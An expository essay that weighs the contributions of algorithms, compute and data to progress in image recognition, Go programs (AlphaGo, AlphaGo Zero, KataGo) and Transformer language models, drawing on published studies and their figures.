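The Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 pixels square, and treats them like the words of a sentence. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet. It has to learn from examples how the patches relate to each other, while a convolutional network has built-in assumptions, such as that nearby pixels belong together.

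*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested how much data makes up for the built-in assumptions about images that Vision Transformers lack, by training them and ResNets on random subsets of JFT-300M. With 9 million pictures, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed about as much compute to run, but with 90 million or more it did better. On the full collection, Vision Transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. The best one got 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a very large ResNet that took about four times as much compute to train.

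These results fitted Welling's view that built-in assumptions help when data is scarce and hold a network back when it is plentiful. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) disputed the second claim in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pointed out that many comparisons had used the original 2015 ResNet, a weak baseline, to represent convolutional networks. They took NFNet, a 2021 convolutional design, and trained it without changes on about 4 billion labelled pictures, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss followed a smooth scaling law, and the best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They estimated that on the same chips a Vision Transformer would have needed 120,000 core-hours to reach 90.2% and 280,000 to reach 90.45%.

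Without extra data, the best NFNet had reached 86.8%. More data and compute therefore added 3.6 points, while replacing convolution with a Transformer at a similar budget added almost nothing. Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson" of Sutton's essay. They limit the claim to "sensibly designed" models, meaning ones that are flexible enough and train stably. Designing such models took a lot of algorithmic work, since NFNet came out of nine years of improvements to AlexNet.

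Other comparisons also shrink the gap. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes updating a ResNet step by step with design choices borrowed from Transformers until it was competitive with them. The paper notes that the two families had also been trained differently, so earlier comparisons had mixed the effects of training and architecture. Design still mattered at the largest scale, but by a modest factor. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports that a hybrid of convolution and attention, the Transformer's main operation, matched a leading Vision Transformer's 90.45% accuracy with 1.5 times less computation.

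Not everyone accepts that convolutional networks and Transformers are evenly matched. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) argues that convolutional networks can adopt most of the Transformer's improvements only by using more computation, and that Nvidia's recent chips have widened the Transformer's advantage. Smith's team optimised NFNet for TPU-v4 and acknowledges that it runs less well on other chips. Which architecture does better therefore depends partly on the hardware, as Hooker's "hardware lottery" would predict. Smith's team also took its Transformer figures from other groups' runs on a slightly smaller dataset, so the match is approximate.

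### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

Another way to isolate the effect of algorithms is to measure how the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on a fixed dataset changes over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI collected popular open-source networks from 2012 to 2019, trained most of them on ImageNet, and noted when each reached AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data.

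The best network of 2019, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original rate would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. Most of the saving came from EfficientNet needing 22 times fewer passes through the pictures, and each pass also took half as many operations. Every network trained on the same pictures, so none of the saving came from a better dataset.

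The exact figure depends on how the gain is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. They also smoothed the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, and this often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. They didn't run careful ablations, which remove one component at a time, so they couldn't say which inventions produced the gain. They suspect several did, including batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and shortcuts that let a signal skip layers.

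They think the factor of 44 probably still understates algorithmic progress. The calculation starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself, and scaling up the methods of 2010 to the same accuracy might have taken enormous amounts of compute. They suggest that such first-time achievements might be worth a factor of 100 or more, which is plausible, but they had no experiment to test it.

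Their figures can also support the view that compute was the main driver. They multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest AI training runs since 2012 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about 80% of that increase comes from physical compute. However, the 25-fold gain is for small image networks, while the largest runs included game-playing systems.

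### A formula fitted to a hundred models

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a single target. They gathered about a hundred published image models with their ImageNet accuracy, year, number of training pictures and estimated compute. They left out later re-implementations and networks that came from an automated search over designs, then fitted this formula:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute relative to AlexNet)

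D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures relative to AlexNet)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C is the model's effective compute and D is its effective data. Because the formula multiplies σ(C) by σ(D), accuracy can't exceed either one. For a 2012 model trained on AlexNet's images, σ(D) is 0.86, so by this formula the methods of 2012, trained on ImageNet alone, would never have passed 86% accuracy, however much compute they used.

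The year terms represent better algorithms. Each year adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. A year of algorithmic progress is therefore worth about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to resampled versions of their data, the average was nine months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is within that interval, and it is longer partly because AlexNet's accuracy is now easy to reach.

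A small example shows how the formula divides the credit. AlexNet's inputs give a predicted accuracy of 61%. A thousand times more compute raises that to 75%, and four years of better algorithms without more compute raise it to 71%. Both together give 80%. The Shapley value averages over the two orders of adding them, so it credits compute with about 12 of the 20 points and algorithms with about 8. Erdil and Besiroglu did this with three inputs for pairs of real models:

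| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet | Vision Transformer (ViT-H/14) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer (ViT-H/14) | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L, a very large ResNet | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, where both men worked, summarises the result as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, but algorithms mattered more in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later.

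The reliability of these shares depends on several assumptions. The formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, because there were too few models to estimate anything more detailed. The year terms also include the effect of whatever else improved over time, including better-tuned training settings. And the formula counts images without regard to quality, so a mislabelled image in JFT-300M has the same weight as an ImageNet photograph that several people checked.

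The evidence comes from published models, not controlled experiments. Teams that used more images usually also used more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate. The estimates for data were so unstable that Erdil and Besiroglu had to build in a prior assumption that the effects were small, to keep some refits from giving unrealistic values.

The 10% for data covers only pictures beyond the original 1.2 million, because the comparison starts from AlexNet. It doesn't measure how much ImageNet itself contributed, so the table is consistent with the view that ImageNet made the whole line of work possible.

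### What a small open dataset was for

The economists Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, studied what datasets contribute to a field besides training examples. They focused on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures in ten categories, each 32 pixels square. Students at a 2008 summer school chose the pictures from the Tiny Images dataset and labelled them by hand. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Alex Krizhevsky, AlexNet's first author, supervised the work.

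CIFAR-10 was hard enough to be interesting and small enough to run on a student's laptop, so researchers could try many designs quickly. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told the economists that Krizhevsky took the tricks people discovered on CIFAR-10 and applied them to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped to create the dataset, doubted that AlexNet would have happened without it. The AlexNet paper supports their accounts. In it, Krizhevsky's team reported that a small network with rectified units learned CIFAR-10 six times faster than one with the older kind of neuron.

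When little compute is available, a small dataset can speed up progress more than a big one because each experiment takes less compute. Researchers could then apply what they had learned to ImageNet. AlexNet's algorithm is therefore partly due to a small dataset that isn't included in the calculations above.

Souza and colleagues also compared citations of 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022. Papers that used CIFAR-10 had more academic citations in the early years than similar papers that used other datasets, and more patent citations later. Papers that used ImageNet remained prominent in the scientific literature. The datasets were associated with influential work, but this may be because good researchers picked good datasets. The economists also dropped the 23 most cited papers as outliers, including the one that introduced ResNet, so their statistics describe ordinary papers rather than breakthroughs.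 Their interviews were also one-sided, since five of the seven people interviewed had links to the institute behind CIFAR-10.

In a survey of 295 researchers who had used the dataset, about 90% said that its free availability was very or extremely important to their choice. The later image experiments used data that isn't freely available. JFT-300M and its successors belong to Google, so outside researchers can't rerun the comparisons of ResNets, Vision Transformers and NFNets on the same pictures. The LAION collections, the largest of which covers about 5 billion web pictures, have since given them a public alternative of similar size.

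## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

A Go program can make its own training examples by playing against itself, because the rules determine who wins, whereas image networks learn from pictures that people have taken and labelled. This makes data and compute hard to separate, and people have cited DeepMind's Go programs as evidence for the importance of data, compute and algorithms alike.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. No computer can check every continuation, so a strong program has to judge which moves are worth considering and who is ahead in an unfinished game.

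### How the 2016 AlphaGo worked

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe a program with one neural network for each of those judgements. They built it in stages.

The AlphaGo team first trained a 13-layer convolutional network, the policy network, to predict the next move in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong amateurs on the KGS Go server. It was right 57% of the time on positions kept out of training, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics chips (GPUs). The team also trained a much cruder predictor on 8 million positions from another server. It was right only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

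Next, a copy of the policy network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day on 50 GPUs, the improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The third stage produced the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on the human games, but it memorised them, with an error of 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the 29 million positions from 160,000 games amounted to far fewer independent examples. The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and trained the network on them for a week. Its error was then 0.226 on those positions and 0.234 on new ones.

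During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations by simulating many of them. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A high P leads the search to try a move early, but the move's bonus shrinks with every visit. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that the crude predictor plays to the end. It then updates Q for every move along the path. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

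AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only to imitate human moves than with the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had pushed the network towards a single best move. The 2016 program therefore still relied on a network trained on human games when it played.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

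### Removing parts and removing chips

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts missing and rated them on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The best rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929.

| Version (one machine, 5 seconds a move) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
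| No quick games | 2,177 |
| No policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Quick games only | 1,457 |

The policy network adds 959 points to the version with quick games only, the value network adds 620, and both together add 1,433. The Shapley value attributes about 886 of those 1,433 points to the policy network and about 547 to the value network. But these gains aren't purely algorithmic. The policy network was trained on human games and the value network on 30 million self-play positions, and the version with neither network didn't use the machine's eight GPUs.

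With one GPU instead of eight, the complete program's Elo rating fell to 2,181, about the same as the version without quick games. Spreading the search over 176 GPUs and 1,202 ordinary processors raised the rating to 3,140, and increasing the number of GPUs to 280 raised it only slightly further, to 3,168. The program used this compute to choose moves, so the usual count of training compute leaves it out.

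### How old the ingredients were

| Ingredient | Date | Age in 2016 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1980 (first design), 1989 (trained by backpropagation) | 36 or 27 |
| Learning rule used in self-play | 1992 | 24 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | 10 |
| Deep networks trained on expert Go moves | 2015 | 1 |
| Google's TPU chips | 2015 | 1 |
| AlphaGo's self-play games | 2015–16 | 0–1 |

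The human games had built up over years of ordinary play on the servers. Wissner-Gross's method of comparing ages would again suggest that data drove the breakthrough, because the self-play games were newer than every algorithm in the table. But they were new because DeepMind had just computed them, so their age is as much evidence for the role of chips as for the role of data.

### AlphaGo Zero starts from random moves

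In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random parameters and learned only from self-play, without human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It replaced AlphaGo's two networks with one that had a policy output and a value output. Its only inputs were the positions of the stones, recent moves and whose turn it was. Unlike AlphaGo, it did not play quick games to the end to evaluate positions.

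The more important change was to use the search during training. Before each self-play move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. The resulting move probabilities, π, were usually much better than the network's own first guess, p. After the game, the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. The middle term trains the network to predict the moves the search chose, and the last term keeps the parameters, θ, small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to copy.

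AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After the three days it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while the older version used 48.

Silver and colleagues didn't say how many machines played the training games, but a rough estimate is 1,100. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so at 150 moves a game, one machine would have needed about nine years to play the 4.9 million games that were finished in three days. Training therefore took a lot of compute, although AlphaGo Zero needed little to play a match.

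The team ran two further experiments to isolate what mattered. In the first, it trained four network designs on the same 2 million self-play games, so the data could not explain any difference in strength. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual one, as in ResNet, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. This is good evidence that the algorithm mattered, although the residual networks also needed more computation per position because they had 39 layers in their main body, compared with 12 in the convolutional networks.

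In the second, the team trained the new network design on the KGS games. This network started out stronger than the self-taught one and remained better at predicting professionals' moves (54% correct against 49%), but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The comparison doesn't show that human games are worse training data, game for game. The self-taught network had about 30 times as many games by the end of its three days, and its examples recorded how the search rated many moves, while each human example recorded only the move played.

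A second, 40-day run with a network twice as deep used 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185. DeepMind had also built AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs. It reached 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, so starting with human knowledge gave no lasting advantage. Without search, the 40-day network's rating was only 3,055, so search during play added about 2,100 points.

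### What the open replications found

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They used 5,000 TPUs to play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. DeepMind released neither the code nor the networks, so other groups rebuilt them. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists several of these rebuilds, including PhoenixGo, from Tencent, and Leela Zero, for which volunteers supplied the computing.

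Facebook's version was the first open program to show convincingly that it could beat top professionals. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report that an early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The main training run used 2,000 GPUs to play about 20 million games over 16 days, and only eight to train the network. Adding more training GPUs would not have helped. The network learned less well when the system played fewer than about ten new games per training step, probably because it was memorising the games it had.

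Tian and colleagues also compared the training procedures of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, using the same small network and 12 hours of training for each. The network trained with AlphaZero's procedure beat the other 100–0. AlphaGo Zero's procedure tests each new network against the best one so far before using it to generate games, while AlphaZero's skips this test. Tian and colleagues think AlphaZero's procedure won because it used the same chips more efficiently. If so, the better algorithm helped by producing more data per unit of compute.

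*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reported a much bigger saving. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, trained KataGo, also from random play with no human games. It surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF, or about one-fiftieth of the compute.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu ran KataGo for about two days with one change removed at a time, and estimated how much longer each version would take to reach the same strength.

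| Change | Extra training time needed without it | Uses knowledge of Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Long searches on a quarter of moves, short ones on the rest | 1.37× | No |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then deleting the wasted tries from the training examples | 1.25× | No |
| Giving layers of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60× | No |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× | No |
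| Also predicting the score and who ends up owning each point | 1.65× | Yes |
| Extra inputs such as capturing threats, and small rule shortcuts | 1.55× | Yes |

The factors multiply to 9.1. The four general changes account for about 3.6× and the two that use knowledge of Go for about 2.6×, so Go knowledge contributed a little over 40% of the measured saving on a logarithmic scale. That share may be too high, because predicting the score and the ownership of points is a case of a more general technique. A program trained only on who won gets no direct feedback about which part of the board decided the game, whereas one that also predicts who owns each point gets feedback on every part of the board. If only the extra inputs and shortcuts count as Go knowledge, its share is about 20%.

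The remaining factor of about five is harder to explain. Wu thinks the short test runs understated the effect of several changes, and he attributes part of the gap to engineering. KataGo probably also gained from starting with a small network and enlarging it during training. By Wu's measure, the first network needed about 1/24 as much computation per position as the final one. ELF used a network the same size as KataGo's final one from the start.

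A saving this large is hard to credit to anything but the algorithm, since neither system learned from human games. But it came partly from learning more from each game. Wu describes self-play learning as short of data, because each game yields only one noisy result, a win or a loss. Mixing long and short searches helps with this. The short searches allow more games to be played, which improves the value estimates, and the long ones provide good moves for the policy to copy.

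The saving may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the best split of compute between finishing games and searching more positions may not be the same for chess as for Go, where games are long. KataGo's first run took 513 GPU-days, but its developers kept training, and later networks have had more than 15,000, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

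### Algorithm, compute or the largest dataset of all

The most common reading is that AlphaGo Zero did without data, so the algorithm deserves the credit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says of the 2017 result that none of the human data was necessary. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce far stronger programs than human expertise can. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes two revolutions in computer Go, first Monte Carlo tree search and then its combination with deep reinforcement learning.

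AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master shows that the program didn't need human games. But it still needed data, and DeepMind replaced 160,000 human games with millions that the program played against itself. The three-day training run would have taken about nine years on one machine.

One interpretation is that compute drove these results, because self-play turns compute into data. The allocation of hardware supports this, since AlphaZero used 78 times as many chips to play games as to train on them, and ELF used 250 times as many. Experiments on smaller games also support it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained AlphaZero to play Hex and could calculate the compute required from the size of the board and the desired strength. Strength rose smoothly with compute, without sudden jumps that might suggest a key insight. He also found that more search during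 play can make up for less training.

Neumann and Gros found the same kind of regularity for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the pattern as an Elo rating that grows with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. These studies kept the algorithm fixed, whereas Wu changed it, and their games are much simpler than full-sized Go.

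Supporters of the data account can answer that self-play produced by far the most Go games available to any of these programs. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run generated 29 million games, about 180 times as many as AlphaGo had from KGS. The strongest evidence for this account is AlphaGo's 2016 value network, which failed when trained on human games but worked when trained on self-play positions, with the same kind of network and the same task. ELF's need for a steady supply of new games also supports this account.

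I find the compute reading and the data reading hard to tell apart, because they describe the same chips doing the same work.

 

The supply of games limited training, so DeepMind used compute to generate more, and changes like Wu's reduced the compute needed. This works only because a computer can play Go and score the result exactly. Nobody can check newly generated text the same way, although developers of reasoning models later found a partial equivalent in problems with checkable answers.

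### How much the designers built in

Gary Marcus disputed the claim that AlphaGo Zero had learned from a blank slate. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats a system's abilities as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the problem, built-in knowledge, and experience. AlphaGo Zero had all of the first three, whereas a blank slate would have almost none. Its designers supplied the rules, the shape of the board, the tree search and the convolutional layers. They also used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected to get eight training examples from each position.

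Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's Atari player, which had no built-in rules or tree search. He suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried that system on Go and that it failed. He argues more firmly that success in Go suggests the same methods will work for similar games, in which both players see everything and one's gain is the other's loss, but doesn't show that they will work elsewhere.

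AlphaZero's results weaken part of the objection. It dropped the rotations and reflections and used almost the same settings for all three games, yet it won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues note that chess and shogi suit convolutional networks less well than Go does, since a pawn's moves depend on where it stands and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Sutton counts search among his general methods, so he can accept that people built in the tree search.

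The designers still supplied the rules, the search and the convolution, but the assumptions built into convolution seem to fit ladders poorly. A ladder is a series of forced moves that can run across the whole board, and beginners learn to read one after a few examples. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training, and ELF still made mistakes with them after 20 million games. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right assumptions for ladders and memorise particular cases instead. Wu gave KataGo inputs that mark ladders. Together with his other Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.55, so a developer could have got the same result without them by using about 55% more compute.

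## The Transformer

Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. They trained it on the same public dataset that rival teams had used, and it translated better than their systems with less compute. Because the data stayed the same, this is one of the clearest cases for crediting an algorithm. The Transformer's later success is harder to attribute, because its advantage over older designs seems to grow with compute.

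### How attention works, and why it trains in parallel

Before 2017 most language systems used recurrent networks, usually the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. A recurrent network reads a passage one word at a time, updating a running summary stored as a list of numbers. Each update needs the previous summary, so the computer can't start on word 500 until it has finished word 499, even if its chip could do thousands of operations at once. Developers can keep the chip busy by training on many passages together, but long passages fill up its memory. Useful information in the first sentence also has to survive hundreds of updates before the network can use it in the last one.

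Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the running summary and relied on attention. The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To process a word, it multiplies that word's query by the key of every word in the passage, which gives each of them a score. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then averages the values using those weights:

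Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls.

Suppose the network is processing "was" in "The cat that the dogs chased was tired", and the scaled scores for "cat", "dogs" and "chased" are 3, 1 and 0 (ignoring the other words). Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by the total, giving weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The weighted average is mostly the value of "cat", so it carries the information that the subject is singular. The 2017 Transformer did eight of these calculations in parallel in each attention layer, so that each could track a different relationship. An average ignores word order, so the model also added numbers that encode each word's position.

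None of this depends on having finished the previous word. During training the computer already has the whole passage, so it can process every word at once in a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very well. (A trained Transformer still writes new text one word at a time.)

The drawback is that attention compares every word with every other, so the work grows with the square of the passage's length. An attention layer takes roughly n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², where n is the number of words and d is now the length of the list that represents each word. For a 25-word sentence and a d of 512, that is about 0.3 million operations for attention and 6.6 million for recurrence. For passages much longer than d words, attention takes more operations.

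### The 2017 translation results

The training data came from WMT 2014, a public translation contest, and included about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. The German set is small by later standards. *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018) puts it at about 116 million English words and 110 million German words. Researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

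| System | English–German BLEU | Training cost (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
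| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On English-to-German translation, even the base Transformer beat every earlier single system in the comparison, with about a third of the training compute of the one that used the least. It also beat combinations of several networks, the best of which scored 26.36 BLEU. On English-to-French, which had eight times as many training sentences, the base model scored below all three rivals, and only the big model beat them. The big model still used only about a fifth of the compute of the next-best single system.

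"Attention Is All You Need" estimates each system's training compute by multiplying its training time by the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's speed. This includes time when the chips are idle, so some of the Transformer's advantage comes from keeping its chips busy rather than from needing less arithmetic.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a set of tests for comparing machine-learning hardware, independently supports the quality gap. It includes GNMT and the Transformer on the same English–German data, and the Transformer is more accurate.

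The Transformer's score came partly from tricks that any network could use. In the team's tests, the base model lost 1.2 points without dropout and 0.5 without label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. Using one attention calculation per layer instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 points. Attention was already in use before the Transformer, whose new step was to remove recurrence. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, had gained 2.8 points by adding attention to an LSTM system.

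The Transformer also had an advantage on smaller datasets. Vaswani and colleagues trained one to work out the grammatical structure of sentences from only about 40,000 examples, and it scored 91.3, while an earlier recurrent network trained on the same examples had scored 88.3. The Vision Transformer, by contrast, needed many more pictures than convolutional networks did.

### How old the ingredients were

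| Ingredient | Date | Age in 2017 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, added to recurrent networks | 2014 | 3 |
| WMT 2014 training sentences | 2014 | 3 |
| Residual connections, as in ResNet | 2015 | 2 |
| Attention without a recurrent network | 2016 | 1 |
| Nvidia P100 graphics chip | 2016 | 1 |
| The complete Transformer design | 2017 | 0 |

Comparing dates, as Wissner-Gross does, would favor the algorithm here, or at most give a tie, since attention is exactly as old as the translation data. The chips were new, but the team used only eight, in one machine, and trained the base model in 12 hours. Someone who credits data could reply that translation was a minor use of the Transformer, and that the breakthrough came when developers trained it on text from the web.

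### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions that together accounted for the 22,000-fold algorithmic progress Ho's team had estimated, but could not do so with small models.

They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on C4, a public corpus of web text. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalisation step from after each layer to before it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44 and a newer type of artificial neuron by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

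These gains overlapped. Four changes made since 2017 should together have given a 3.55× gain, but gave 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

A fully modern Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. The researchers multiplied this gain by estimates from other papers for improvements that are hard to test at this size: 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers. The total was about 76×, and the target was nearly 300 times higher.

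They then looked at scale. They trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, using roughly 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, and fitted the same formula to each:

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

C is the training compute and 1.9 is the estimated unavoidable loss. The exponent α, which sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Six years of improvements barely changed the Transformer's exponent, but the LSTM's was much lower.

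The modern Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows with compute because their scaling exponents differ, at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match an LSTM that used compute C, the Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The gain therefore grows as C^0.28, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. It was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a lower loss. Extrapolation puts it at about 77× at the compute of 2017 and 352× at the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that the researchers use for 2023.

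The only other change whose gain grew this way was the Chinchilla result, a better split of compute between parameters and training text, which was worth 3.7× at 2023 compute. The remaining changes the paper counted gave 2.6×. Multiplying these two factors by the Transformer's gain gives about 3,400 (the paper's unrounded total is 3,360). On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the Transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%.

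Many summaries give a larger total because they follow the study's first version. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, credited 91% of that gain to the same two changes. The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain. The researchers attribute the gap to data selection, errors in the exponents, tokenizers or many small inventions they didn't count.

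Some inventions work better at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by whether their gains depend on compute, and puts the Transformer among those whose gains do. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* gives an example of each kind. Layer normalisation sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, does little for a small model but a lot for a large one.

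### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest experiments used about 10^17 FLOP, so the figure of 352 comes from extending the fitted lines by five orders of magnitude. The small models also performed very poorly, as a loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200.

Small errors in the exponents change the total gain greatly over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer and the Chinchilla result still accounted for most of the gain, so the claim that a few changes dominate is more robust than the estimate of the total.

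The LSTM's exponent is the less reliable of the two, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning at every size might have improved the LSTM's curve. On the other hand, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and a Transformer's ability to use distant words probably matters more in longer passages.

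The 2× figure for mixture of experts may be too low. Forethought cites one study that found a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute. If these studies are right, mixture of experts is a third scale-dependent change, and the first two account for a smaller share.

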